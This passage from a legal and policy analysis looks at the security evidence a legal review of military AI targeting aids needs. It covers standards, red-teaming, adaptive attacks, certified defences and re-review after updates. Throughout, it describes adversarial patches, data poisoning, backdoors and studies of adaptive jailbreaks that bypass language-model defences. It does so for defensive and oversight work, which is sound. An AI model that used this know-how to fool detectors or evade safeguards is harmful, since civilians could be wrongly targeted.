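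Section 1513 builds on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, an existing programme that requires many contractors to prove that they protect sensitive information. According to *Navigating the evolving cybersecurity landscape*, an overview by the law firm Wolf Theiss, the Pentagon began phasing in the programme on 10 November 2025. A certificate may show that a supplier guards its files well, but not how the supplier's model responds to a printed adversarial patch.

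Cybersecurity is one of the few safety questions on which Congress and the Pentagon seem to agree, according to an analysis in Lawfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth included AI "employed securely" in his definition of responsible AI in January 2026. A House Armed Services Committee draft for the 2027 act proposes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Legal reviewers with access to those reports could learn about a weakness that another command had already found.

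### The British directive on dependable AI

The UK Ministry of Defence's AI guidance, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which Sari and Evans criticise for its three paragraphs on law, offers more on security. It expressly covers software that recognises objects in surveillance images and decision-support tools that develop courses of action, so it applies to a targeting aid regardless of the dispute over what counts as a means of warfare.

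The directive binds the ministry's staff wherever it uses the word "must", while "should" marks recommended practice. Several of the binding requirements would produce evidence for a legal review:

- Staff must analyse reasonable security threats for the setting in which they intend to use the AI. The directive recommends, but doesn't require, that they include threats to the development environment, suppliers and the data chain.
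- They must put safeguards in place against those threats and report any remaining known vulnerability to the person who owns the risk.
- They must record the origin of data from its collection until it reaches the AI.
- They must keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification.
- They must analyse how people and AI will divide the work, partly to provide evidence for legal reviews.

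These requirements are broad enough to cover poisoning, backdoors and trucks painted to fool the system. However, the passages on threat analysis don't list each attack method, so the team doing the analysis has to identify them.

A recommendation on software that gives "advice" is especially relevant to targeting aids. Under it, staff should identify other sources of the same information, and where those sources got it, to understand how much the AI influences the operator. A reviewer could use that analysis to check whether an officer's second source is independent of the first.

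If the ministry buys a robotic or autonomous system built for civilian use, the directive also requires staff to identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions its designers expected and those of war, and to test how far performance drops. The directive specifically includes malicious action by an adversary in that difference. For example, a vehicle detector made for traffic cameras may have been tested in snow and rain, but probably not against a driver trying to make it mistake a lorry for a tank.

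Although the directive uses the word "must", a team that can't meet a requirement may depart from it after assessing and managing the extra risk. The cover note calls the directive "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of applying the directive. The second part of *JSP 936*, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, so outsiders can't check how strictly teams rate these risks.

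### NATO, the EU and the NIST taxonomy

NATO adds requirements mainly when a system connects to its networks. *Automated regulatory compliance for AI systems in the security domain* explains that the alliance generally issues guidance and recommendations, while the rules on defence AI are national. A system on NATO infrastructure needs further accreditation and security controls, in addition to meeting any EU rules on selling the product. Mykolas Romeris University (2026) describes the publicly known part of this framework, but some of the content is restricted. A legal reviewer with the right clearance might therefore find relevant requirements that an outside researcher can't.

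NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI when Britain issued its directive in November 2024. Shared certification would save allies from repeating each other's tests, but each ally would still need its own legal review.

Civilian product law can also apply to some military suppliers. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act exempts defence products but not dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The act requires manufacturers to manage vulnerabilities, supply regular security updates and prove the integrity of their products. An army that buys the same image-analysis software as a port authority may benefit from those duties. The army would lose that benefit by ordering a version made only for military use, unless it wrote similar duties into the contract.

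NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning is not binding, but it gives reviewers a common vocabulary. It classifies attacks by stage and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. For models that classify or predict, its main categories are evasion, poisoning and attacks on privacy. For generative models, it also covers supply-chain attacks and planted instructions. These categories help a reviewer write a threat model, which states what an attacker is assumed to know, want and be able to access or alter. If a supplier reports that its detector is "resistant to adversarial attack", the reviewer can ask which kinds of attack it resists, at which stage, and how much the attacker is assumed to know about the model.

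| Document | What it requires | Is it binding? | Does it cover attacks on the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Instruction 8510.01 | Security authorisation before use | Yes, within the Pentagon | Mostly through general controls |
| US Department of Defense AI guide | Suggested controls for each stage of an AI system's life | No | Yes, including poisoning, backdoors and evasion |
| NDAA Section 1512 | A department-wide AI security policy | Yes, on the Pentagon | Yes, but it doesn't name evasion |
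| NDAA Section 1513 | A security framework for AI that the Pentagon acquires | Yes, on the Pentagon, and on contractors through procurement rules | Yes, including poisoning, tampering and theft |
| JSP 936 | Threat analysis, safeguards and data records | Partly, on ministry staff | Yes, in general terms |
| NATO's published work | Accreditation for systems on NATO infrastructure | Guidance, apart from accreditation | An AI certification standard was in development in 2024 |
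| NIST taxonomy | Nothing | No | Yes, in the most detail |

### When a company supplies the model

All these standards are harder to apply when a private company builds the model, because the company holds most of the evidence. The buyer may receive only a program that accepts an image and returns a label, which is enough for a reviewer to check for some attacks but not others.

The ministry can test printed patches with only the program, some vehicles and a drone. Searching for the worst possible alteration to an image is much easier with the model's weights. A tester who has them can work out in a single calculation how a small change to each of the 307,200 values in a 320-pixel-square colour image would affect the model's error. Without the weights, a tester could change one value at a time and watch the model's confidence score, but that would take 307,201 queries, including one for the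 original image. At ten queries a second, it would take more than eight hours to find the direction of a single step on a single image. Better methods need far fewer queries, but a contract that limits queries could still make a thorough search impossible.

Even a tester who has the model's weights can't tell from those millions of numbers which trigger an attacker chose for a backdoor. The training data is often more useful, because methods such as AutoDetect can search the images for suspicious patches. Testers can't use this approach if the supplier has deleted the images or bought the model from someone else.

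Suppliers have fair reasons to refuse access. The weights may be their most valuable property, and every extra copy increases the risk that an enemy will steal them. As a compromise, the ministry's testers could work on the supplier's premises, on a machine from which nobody can copy the model. The supplier would keep control of the weights, and the reviewer would get results from people who don't work for the supplier.

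The contract should settle access in advance. The US guide recommends putting security standards into contract language, holding suppliers to the same standards as the organisation that will use the system, and obtaining documents on the origin and reliability of the data. It also calls for a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a program. For a targeting aid, a ministry should probably add:

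- the right to have independent testers attack the model, without a low limit on queries;
- access to the training data, or at least to a record of who collected and labelled it;
- prompt notice of any vulnerability that the supplier or another customer finds;
- notice before the supplier changes the model, with a record of the change.

The last term matters because suppliers often stay involved after the sale. According to *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), many AI products will need constant monitoring, updates and refinements from their suppliers during use. Armed forces without enough technical knowledge will also depend on the suppliers' advice, and may be unable to tell whether an update has fixed a weakness or introduced one.

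A state must reach its own legal conclusion, but it can use evidence from a supplier or an ally. The Pentagon has a sensible model for this in how its own organisations share security files. The receiving organisation can reuse earlier tests to save time and money, but must check that they meet the needs of the new use. Britain has a similar rule for foreign AI, under which the responsible officer must be satisfied that it meets UK policy even if an ally has already approved it. Suppose an ally tested an aid for finding warships at sea and Britain wants to use it to find military trucks in towns. The tests of the supplier's computer security may still be valid, but the tests of the model would be little help in judging how easily an enemy could make it mistake a civilian truck for a military one.

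### Telling companies what the law requires

Sari and Evans argue that the British defence ministry should involve companies in legal review much earlier. Companies now do a large share of military AI development, so a company could spend years on a targeting aid before a government lawyer finds a serious problem. The ministry would then have to pay for an expensive redesign or risk breaking the law. This is a concern because the sums are large. In September 2025 Britain entered a partnership with Palantir under which up to £750 million could be invested in AI-enabled technologies.

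They recommend that the ministry treat legal questions separately from ethical ones, work out exactly what its legal obligations require, set out detailed expectations for industry, and contact companies early in a system's development. JSP 936 leaves much of this to the companies. It tells them to take their own legal advice on the rules that apply to developing their product, including data and intellectual property rules. A company could follow that instruction carefully without getting legal advice on distinction or proportionality.

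For security, the ministry would have to turn legal rules into requirements that engineers can implement and measure. A requirement such as "The aid must comply with the principle of distinction" gives a developer almost nothing to work with. It would be more useful to require the developer to report how often printable patterns cause the aid to label civilian vehicles as military, and to ensure that the officer can always see the original image without the aid's label. The developer can act on both requirements while the design is still easy to change.

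Lawyers often disagree about what the rules require, as Sari and Evans stress, so a ministry that publishes detailed requirements has to take a position on disputed questions, and its opponents may later quote that position in court. The ministry might also reveal which attacks it fears most. It could avoid some of these problems by publishing general requirements and giving the sensitive details only to companies with security clearance. This would be harder on small firms, which are less likely to have clearance.

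Companies might also design defenses only against the listed attacks. That risk is a good reason to keep an independent review at the end, but it hardly justifies keeping the requirements secret until then.

### Risk to the mission and risk to civilians

These standards help a reviewer find out how secure an aid is, but none of the published ones appears to set a limit on the risk to civilians. The US guide lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate, and accepts that there is no single answer to which security criteria are sufficient. If tests showed that a cheap pattern caused the aid to recommend one civilian truck in 50 as a target, one headquarters might authorise the aid because its mission is urgent, and another might refuse. Both could be following the guide. Urgency can matter under IHL too, but the guide gives authorising officials no test for deciding when it does.

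Section 1513 requires security in proportion to the "national security or foreign policy risks" of theft or tampering. The Pentagon must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development. A wrongful strike on civilians can damage a country's foreign policy, so the wording can cover civilian deaths. But it covers them according to the harm they do to the United States, whereas assessing proportionality in attack means weighing the expected harm to the civilians themselves.

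The British directive comes closer to addressing the legal question. Staff must identify everyone whom the AI affects, including civilians and the targets of military action, and assess the effects on each group. They must then rate the project's risk by likelihood and impact, which determines who has to approve it. The part of the armed forces or ministry running the project can approve "minor" and "moderate" risks, while "severe" and "critical" ones go to one of the ministry's top civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers. This ensures that someone senior reviews the riskiest projects, but the directive doesn't specify how many wrongful strikes would be too many.

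The directive does suggest one possible benchmark. If the performance of an existing method is acceptable, it may be appropriate to show that the AI is at least equivalent overall. This is a reasonable standard for ordinary errors, but it works badly for manipulation. Suppose human analysts mistake 20 in every 1,000 civilian trucks for military ones. The aid mistakes only 10 in 1,000 ordinary trucks, but 400 in 1,000 that carry an enemy's pattern. If $p$ is the share of civilian trucks with the pattern, the aid's expected number of errors per 1,000 trucks is

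$$10(1-p) + 400p = 10 + 390p$$

The aid does better than the analysts when fewer than about 2.6 per cent of the trucks carry the pattern and worse when more do, and the enemy decides how many carry it.

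## What proof of security should a legal review demand?

A ministry's security records may show that nobody has tampered with a targeting aid's files, but not how many civilian trucks an enemy could trick it into listing as targets. Buchan expects technical experts to convince the legal reviewer that an AI system is secure, but doesn't list the evidence they should provide. Ordinary certification is little help, and Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, write that current procedures are carried over from conventional systems and offer little clarity on measures specific to AI.

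### The evidence file

No treaty lists the evidence a reviewer should ask for. Some of the items below come from lawyers and defence ministries, some from researchers who weren't thinking of legal reviews, and the rest are inferences from the law. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that testers should study a defence and change tactics to beat it, as a determined opponent would. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues for judging a defence by the detector's final output.

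| Item | What the reviewer should learn from it | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | What the enemy knows, can alter and wants | Inference from "in some or all circumstances" in Article 36 |
| Origin of the data and the model | Who could have tampered with them | The British AI directive (data) and the Pentagon's AI security guide (model) |
| Red-team results | Whether people playing the enemy can fool the aid | Nasr and colleagues, for language models |
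| Performance under attack | How often the aid errs, and in which direction | Zheng and colleagues, and Woo and Lee, for detectors |
| Effect of each failure on civilians | Who would be hurt if nobody noticed | Inference from distinction, proportionality and precautions |
| Fallback procedures | What staff do when they can't trust the aid | Inference from Article 57 |
| Logs | What the aid showed and what the officer then did | Kwik, and the British plans for a targeting network |

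A threat model should be specific enough that someone could show it to be wrong. It might say, for example, "The enemy can put printed patterns up to two metres wide on any vehicle in territory it holds. It knows which public detector the developers started from. It can't get into our network." *AI and International Security*, Puscas's study for the UN's disarmament research institute, divides attacks into those on confidentiality, integrity and availability. For a targeting aid, that means stealing the model, changing its output or stopping it from working. Changed output is the most direct danger to civilians.

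The threat model should also state how much access the testers had. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who know everything about a model, those who see its confidence scores, and those who see only its final answers. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the design, and a reviewer should want a good reason for assuming less. A supplier may want to assume the least access because an enemy usually can't send test images to a military system, but the enemy might capture a copy or practise on the public model that the aid came from.

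Records of origin will often have gaps. Liezenga and colleagues write that developing military detectors without public data or pretrained models is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. The file should therefore cover both the model the developers started from and the images they added, and it should state what is unknown. A gap means the reviewer can't rule out a backdoor, though it doesn't prove tampering.

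For each successful attack, the file should record which output changed, what an officer would probably have done next, and who would have been in danger. Buchan gives the example of altering a school bus so that a system mistakes it for a military transport. A test report that only counts misread vehicles gives the bus the same weight as an empty van, so the reviewer also needs an estimate of the people at risk.

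Fallback procedures should specify the signs of trouble, the person who can suspend the aid, and the method staff will use instead. Woo and Lee suggest that software could detect such signs by looking for abnormal patterns on the surfaces of vehicles or checking whether a detection stays consistent from one video frame to the next. Staff also need to practice the fallback, because if they haven't chosen targets without the aid for two years, they may not be able to do it under fire.

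Logs should record the original input, the model version, the recommendation, what the analyst saw, the decision and when it was made. Without the original image, an investigator can't tell an error caused by a truck painted to fool the model from an ordinary mistake.

In their Lieber Institute article, Vestner and Borgesano point to military "cyber ranges" and similar AI laboratories as sources of evidence. They also describe proposals for structured examinations that would assess every piece of software by the same method. They warn that realistic simulation remains particularly hard.

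### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An aid makes 2,000 nominations a month. The enemy can interfere with 5 per cent of them, its attacks succeed 40 per cent of the time, and analysts miss 30 per cent of the resulting errors. Success here means that the aid nominates a civilian object. The number of wrongful nominations that get past the analysts is

$$W = N \times t \times s \times m$$

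where $N$ is the number of nominations, $t$ the share that the enemy can touch, $s$ the attack success rate and $m$ the share of errors that analysts miss. The result is $2{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.40 \times 0.30 = 12$ a month.

Suppose the developers then harden the aid, for example by training it on altered images, and cut the attack success rate to 5 per cent. The table compares the two versions and also shows what happens if the analysts look at the same falsified data as the aid and catch nothing.

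| Aid | What the analysts see | Attack success | Errors missed | Wrongful nominations a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not hardened | Independent data | 40% | 30% | 12 |
| Hardened | Independent data | 5% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Not hardened | The same falsified data | 40% | 100% | 40 |
| Hardened | The same falsified data | 5% | 100% | 5 |

Suppose both versions score 98 per cent on clean images, meaning images that no enemy has tampered with. That score contains no information about $t$, $s$ or $m$, so reviewers can't use it to distinguish between any of the four rows.

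A reviewer who had only the accuracy score and the analysts' usual miss rate would forecast in every case that 12 errors get through, assuming that 2 per cent of all 2,000 nominations are wrong and analysts miss 30 per cent of the errors. (The match with the 12 above is a coincidence.) About 11 ordinary errors get through among the 1,900 untouched nominations, and the missed errors among the manipulated nominations add to that number. The totals for the first three rows are about 23, 13 and 51.

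The result is only as accurate as its inputs. The red team can measure $s$. The force can measure $m$ by slipping known false nominations into the analysts' queue during an exercise, preferably without telling the analysts which day. Nobody can measure $t$ in advance, because the enemy partly decides it. If the enemy can touch 10 per cent of nominations, every figure in the table's last column doubles. The file should therefore give results for several values of $t$, with the intelligence supporting each.

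### What a test without failures proves

A supplier may report that testers attacked an aid many times and never fooled it. How reassuring that is depends on the number of attempts. If each attack succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them fail is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a result, set this chance to 5 per cent:

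$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call $3/n$ the 95 per cent upper bound because, if the true success rate were higher, a test would show no successes less than one time in 20. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Attacks tried, none successful | Upper bound on the success rate | Wrongful nominations a month at that bound |
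|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 3 |
| 60 | 5% | 1.5 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.03 |

The last column uses the example's other numbers and assumes that the analysts see independent data. To support the claim that hardening cut the attack success rate to 5 per cent, a supplier needs about 60 attempted attacks with no successes. If one of the 60 succeeds, the upper bound on that rate rises to about 8 per cent.

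Attack attempts are often less independent than they look. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 kinds of printed patch at various distances, angles and light levels, producing 540 frames. If a defence had stopped the attack in all 540, dividing 3 by 540 would suggest an attack success rate below 0.6 per cent. But frames of the same patch tend to succeed or fail together. Dividing 3 by the 30 patches instead gives a bound of 10 per cent, which is much safer to rely on.

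The bound also holds only for attacks like those tried, however many attempts are made. Zheng and colleagues retrained a defence called Adyolo on a large collection of patches and then measured how well a protected detector found people, on a scale from 0 to 100. The detector scored between 71 and 79 against five kinds of patch from the training collection, but 22 and 38 against two kinds that weren't in it.

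Results also change with the setting. Liezenga and colleagues compared their poisoning test with an earlier one that used the same basic method against the same type of detector, YOLOv3, with 30 per cent of the training images poisoned. The earlier attack succeeded 75.7 per cent of the time on one public image collection and 48.5 per cent on another. In their own test, on military vehicles, the success rate never exceeded 28.9 per cent. The difference favoured the defender here, but it could easily go the other way. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a system trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe may do worse in the tropics, partly because developers keep tuning it to the place where they test it.

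### Testing against attackers who adapt

One way to test a defence is to run a collection of known attacks against it. This requires few resources and lets a buyer compare products, but a developer can prepare for those attacks, and a real enemy won't limit itself to them. An adaptive tester tries an attack, looks at how the system responds, and uses that to change the next attempt.

A defence can do well on fixed tests and still fail against attackers who adapt to it. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes the same pattern. These results concern language models, so they apply more directly to an aid that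 summarises intelligence reports than to one that finds trucks.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded on every case. A reviewer should therefore ask for testing by human attackers as well as software, and should check that the testers knew which defences were in place. The reviewer should also consider how much effort the testers made. Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence secure if a day's work on rented computers could break it, and an enemy state has the resources for more than that.

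Even a very thorough test cannot prove that a defense is secure, only that the testers failed to break it. A red-team report that gives only the final score is therefore weak evidence. It should also list what the testers tried, how long they spent, and what they would have tried next.

The evidence on image detectors is more mixed. Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences on 11 detectors and found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing defences. One defence, SAC, was easy to bypass, but another, PAD, remained fairly robust, apparently because it relies on a complex model that attackers find hard to optimise against.

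Legal reviewers should care about PAD's drawbacks. It took about 30 seconds per image, so it might suit a strike that staff plan over several days but not live video. With printed patches in the physical world, it also tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image. A targeting aid with this defence could become harder to fool but also remove civilians next to the target from the image.

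Supplier reports may use the wrong measure. In the same comparison, the method that located patches most accurately did not reduce attack success the most. A claim that a filter "detects 95 per cent of patches" therefore doesn't show how often the aid will recommend the wrong target.

Zheng and colleagues mainly report results for patches that hide people from a detector, and Woo and Lee studied patches that hide cars. A legal reviewer needs separate figures for attacks that make civilian objects look military and for attacks that hide civilians near a real target.

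Woo and Lee want tests of aerial detectors to include patches in physically meaningful places, such as on or around a car, as well as changes to pixels. Military red-teaming programmes could go further. DARPA's SABER programme, in which teams attack real battlefield systems under realistic conditions, is a good model for a review, provided that the teams also look for attacks that would lead to civilian harm. A team that tries only to hide tanks will probably miss those attacks.

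### Certified defences

A certified defence offers something that testing can't: a mathematical guarantee against every attack of a defined kind, including those nobody has invented. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, describe a recent one for patches on images. It works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image, each with a blank rectangle (a mask) in a different place. Arrange the masks so that a patch of the assumed size, wherever it is, lies completely behind exactly $k$ of them. The main tests used $k=6$.
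2. Ask the model to label every copy.
3. If all the copies get the same label, accept it.
4. If the labels differ and one label appears exactly $k$ times, choose that one, because it probably comes from the copies in which a mask hid the patch.
5. Otherwise, choose the most common label.

On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, the best version labelled 84.5 per cent of clean images correctly, against 84.8 per cent for the same model without the defence. For a patch covering 2 per cent of the image, its certified accuracy was 75.5 per cent, compared with 62.1 per cent for PatchCleanser, an earlier leading method. The defence therefore reduces accuracy on clean images very little, but about a quarter of the images still have no certified correct label. On an easier collection with only ten kinds of object, certified accuracy was 99.0 per cent, so a supplier can report a much higher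 figure by choosing an easy task.

CertMask's guarantee covers one rectangular patch whose size the defender knows, but an enemy can use two patches or a larger one. CertMask also labels whole images, whereas a surveillance aid has to find objects first. For a patch covering 2 per cent of a 224-by-224-pixel image, the masks were 48 pixels on each side. A truck in a drone image may be smaller than that, and then the mask that hides the patch will hide the truck too.

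Certified defences for detectors exist, but so far they have performed worse in practice than uncertified ones. In a limited test by Zheng and colleagues, with one patch on each image, the YOLOv3 detector scored 69 with the better of two certified methods, 87 with the best uncertified method and 32 with no defence. A reviewer would have to choose between a weaker defence with a guarantee and a stronger one without. The certified defence may be better against an enemy with the time and skill to adapt, but only if the enemy's patches fit the assumptions behind the guarantee.

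The word "certified" may also mislead officers. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include a researcher from Australia's defence science agency, points out that a certificate guarantees only that a limited change to the input won't change the answer. The answer can still be wrong, since a model that labelled every image "military truck" would earn a certificate every time. An image that an enemy has already altered can also receive a certificate.

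Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates can weaken security, because an attacker who sees them learns where successful alterations may lie. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. In a legal review, a certificate can replace many tests for one kind of patch, but an analyst still has to check the target, and most certificates don't cover backdoors.

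### How much security is enough?

Neither Article 36 nor the rules on attack set a numerical threshold. Three thresholds seem plausible, but all are inferences rather than settled law.

One possible standard is that the aid, under attack, should do no worse than a human team. The British directive suggests something similar for performance in general. The comparison is attractive because without the aid, people would still choose targets by other means, and they make mistakes too. A fair test must expose both the aid and the human team to deception, since a good dummy gun can fool a person as well as a model.

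But the result depends on whether the reviewer compares rates or totals. Suppose a human team makes 200 nominations a month and 3 of them are wrongful, a rate of 1.5 per cent. The unhardened aid in the worked example has a lower rate from manipulation, 0.6 per cent, but it makes ten times as many nominations and so leaves 12 wrongful ones. A reviewer who considers only the rate could approve a system that endangers four times as many civilian objects. The human team also isn't necessarily a lawful standard. If it skips checks that it could feasibly make, matching its record is little evidence that the aid is lawful.

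A stricter threshold would refuse approval while anyone knows of a route from manipulation to civilian harm. This fits the duty to ensure respect for IHL, since a state can hardly ignore a dangerous pattern it knows about. Applied literally, though, the rule would rule out almost every aid, because good testers nearly always find something. It would also make approval easier for a ministry that tested less, since it would know of fewer routes. The rule makes more sense if it applies only to routes that nobody has blocked. A pattern that causes a model error is then tolerable if a separate check reliably catches the error before a strike.

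The remaining candidate is the best feasible protection, a standard taken from Article 57. It lets a small state do less than a rich one and doesn't require the impossible. On its own, however, it never leads to a refusal. If the best feasible protection still left 40 wrongful nominations a month, the aid would pass.

The most defensible approach starts from feasibility and uses the other two as limits. A state should adopt every feasible protection and use tested checks to block every known route to civilian harm. It should refuse the aid if it would still cause more harm than a human team facing the same tricks. Article 57's duty to keep civilian harm as low as feasible gives some support for that last step, although Sari and Evans would not apply its rule on means and methods of attack to advisory software.

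In the worked example, the unhardened aid fails this test even if it outperforms the human team, because the developers have a feasible way to cut wrongful nominations from 12 to 1.5. The unhardened aid could pass if hardening made the aid fail to detect many more civilians near real targets. The reviewer would then have to compare the two kinds of harm rather than simply pick the version with the lower attack success rate.

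### From test results to conditions of use

Reviewers may still approve a system after a bad result, under conditions that depend on the result. One of Buchan's suggestions for systems that the experts can't show to be secure is to limit them to defensive purposes. For example, a targeting aid might nominate drones approaching a base as targets, but not trucks in a town.

| What the evidence shows | Possible condition of use |
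|---|---|
| A printed pattern makes civilian trucks look military | Inspect every nominated truck with a sensor that doesn't feed the aid |
| Analysts catch nothing when someone changes the coordinates | Take the position from a source outside the aid's network |
| Analysts miss twice as many errors after 40 nominations in a shift | Allow no more than 40 nominations per analyst per shift |
| The red team tested only in temperate farmland | Use the aid only in similar terrain |
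| The certificate covers one small patch | Keep all human checks, whether or not the aid's label has a certificate |
| Nobody knows who trained the original model | Require independent evidence for every target, in every place |

Each condition should have a measurable purpose. In the worked example, an independent sensor that catches 80 per cent of the errors the analysts miss would reduce wrongful nominations from 12 to 2.4. The force should test in an exercise whether the sensor achieves that rate with the same patterns that caused the aid's errors.

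The reviewer should also check whether the force can meet the condition. If a drone needs ten minutes to inspect each target, 2,000 nominations require 333 hours of inspection a month, or about 11 hours a day. Limiting the condition to 300 trucks in towns would cut this to 50 hours. This limit is a reasonable compromise only if the tests show that the other 1,700 nominations carry much less risk to civilians. An enemy who learns of the limit may also move its patterns to the trucks that nobody inspects.

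If reviewers suspect a backdoor, limiting where or when the system is used helps little, so the remaining options are to check every target independently, replace the model or refuse approval.

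## When must a system be reviewed again?

A legal reviewer approves one version of a targeting aid, using evidence about the attacks that testers knew how to make. Engineers then patch the aid and retrain it on new images, commanders take it to new places, and researchers publish new ways to fool it. Article 36 requires a review only of a "new" weapon, means or method of warfare, and the treaty doesn't define "new". Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski report in the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024) that experts meeting in Sydney in 2023 named deciding which modifications need another review as one of the key challenges for autonomous weapons.

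### Material change

Buchan argues that an existing weapon, means or method becomes new when someone makes a material change to it, and that states must judge this case by case. A program that defends a state's own computer network needs a new review if engineers modify it to pursue attackers into the attackers' own networks, because it now does something different. A drone made smaller and lighter to save fuel doesn't need one, because it works as before. On this view, states don't have to keep reviewing an AI system throughout the system's life.

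The text supports this reading quite well. The word "new" has to exclude something, and it would exclude almost no modern software if every update made a system new. The four stages in Article 36 also end when the system enters service. There is also a practical argument, which Buchan doesn't make. If every update required a review, an aid updated weekly would need 52 reviews a year, and few states have the lawyers and engineers for that.

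States differ on how much a system must change before it needs another review. The Australian Department of Defence's "materially modified" test matches Buchan's, while Britain reviews a system again after any change in its use or capability. A small change in a detector's accuracy could therefore require a new review in Britain but not in Australia. The UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) lists software for processing target data among the things that need review, and adds that new uses of existing equipment may need one too. The ICRC's 2006 guide includes weapons modified after a favourable review but doesn't specify how big the modification must be.

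### Review throughout a system's life

Buchan disagrees with Australia's 2024 guide, which continues the review of autonomous weapons after they enter service, and with an article by Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders. In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), Damian Copeland describes three stages of such a review. In the first, lawyers tell the designers what the law requires. In the second, they decide whether the weapon is lawful before anyone uses it in war. In the third, the "governance stage", the state monitors whether the weapon remains lawful while forces use it.

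Article 36 gives this position limited support because it covers only "new" weapons. Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions supports it better. *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (Goussac and Liivoja, 2026) points out that the duty to ensure respect for IHL isn't limited to new weapons or to the time before use, so it suits systems whose behaviour may change after fielding. States also agreed in Geneva in 2023 that they must ensure compliance throughout a weapon system's life, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. However, a state could do that without repeating the formal review.

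A state should compare each new version of a system with the one the reviewers approved. If it compares each version only with the previous one, it may never notice a material change that builds up gradually. Suppose an aid wrongly marks as military 2 per cent of civilian trucks with a certain pattern, and each monthly retraining raises that rate by a tenth of its current value. The first rise, from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent, would not seem material, but after 12 months the rate is $2\times1.1^{12}$, or about 6.3 per cent.

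The two positions are closer than they seem, because a state can't apply Buchan's test unless someone keeps measuring how the aid behaves, and the governance stage doesn't have to include a full review of every update. Wolf, Sanders and colleagues (2024) report in *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a second Sydney meeting discussed legal review as a process as well as an outcome. A workable review process probably needs engineers to monitor the aid continuously and lawyers to make a new decision when the results warrant one.

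### Systems that learn in service

Comparing versions is much harder if the model keeps learning during operations, because its behavior may change within a day. Lundgren and Wood (2026) write in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that weapon systems that learn in real time almost certainly can't undergo the testing required before fielding. The same problem applies to a targeting aid, with the added danger that the enemy can influence what the aid learns by choosing what to show it.

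A reviewer could approve limits on what an aid can learn instead of approving one fixed version. For example, an aid might learn from analysts' corrections how to order its list, but not be able to lower the confidence level at which it reports a truck as military. The reviewer would have to consider everything the aid could learn before the next check, since a review that only examines past behaviour comes too late to prevent an unlawful attack. It is usually simpler to collect new data during operations and retrain the aid in batches. Each version then has a number and a test record, and the force can return to an earlier version if the new one goes wrong.

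### Five events after approval

The table applies both positions to five events. These answers are inferences from the general arguments.

| Event | Material-change test | Review throughout the system's life |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch | No review if the aid's output stays the same | Record the patch and check the output |
| Retraining on battlefield data | Review if errors or uses change materially | Test every version, and send significant changes to a lawyer |
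| New underlying language model | Review in nearly every case | Review |
| Published attack on the same model family | Probably no review, because the aid hasn't changed | Try the attack on the aid and reconsider the conditions of use |
| Evidence of tampering | Review if someone changed the aid or falsified the earlier evidence | Suspend the affected functions, investigate, then decide whether the approval stands |

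A security patch that fixes a login page is like Buchan's lighter drone. Engineers can confirm this by running the same stored images through the old and new versions and comparing the results. Some of the images should contain adversarial patterns, because a patch could change the results under attack without changing them on clean images. A patch that filters images before they reach the detector is different, because it might remove people from the picture, as the PAD defence sometimes did.

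**Retraining** is harder to classify. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks, autonomous weapons stop recognising them, and engineers update the software. If the model learns that tyres on top of a vehicle suggest a tank, it will find more tanks, but it may also mistake a civilian lorry carrying spare tyres for one. Its task is the same, but its ability to distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones has changed. Nobody can tell whether that change is material without testing the new version on civilian vehicles.

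Under US Army policy, the original legal opinion becomes invalid if soldiers substantially change a system's intended use or anticipated effects. McKee and Colclough ask when retraining on new enemy tactics counts as such a change, and suggest that the Army define this. A sensible definition would be based on the effects on civilians, since retraining that doubles the number of tanks found may matter less legally than retraining that slightly raises the number of lorries mistaken for tanks.

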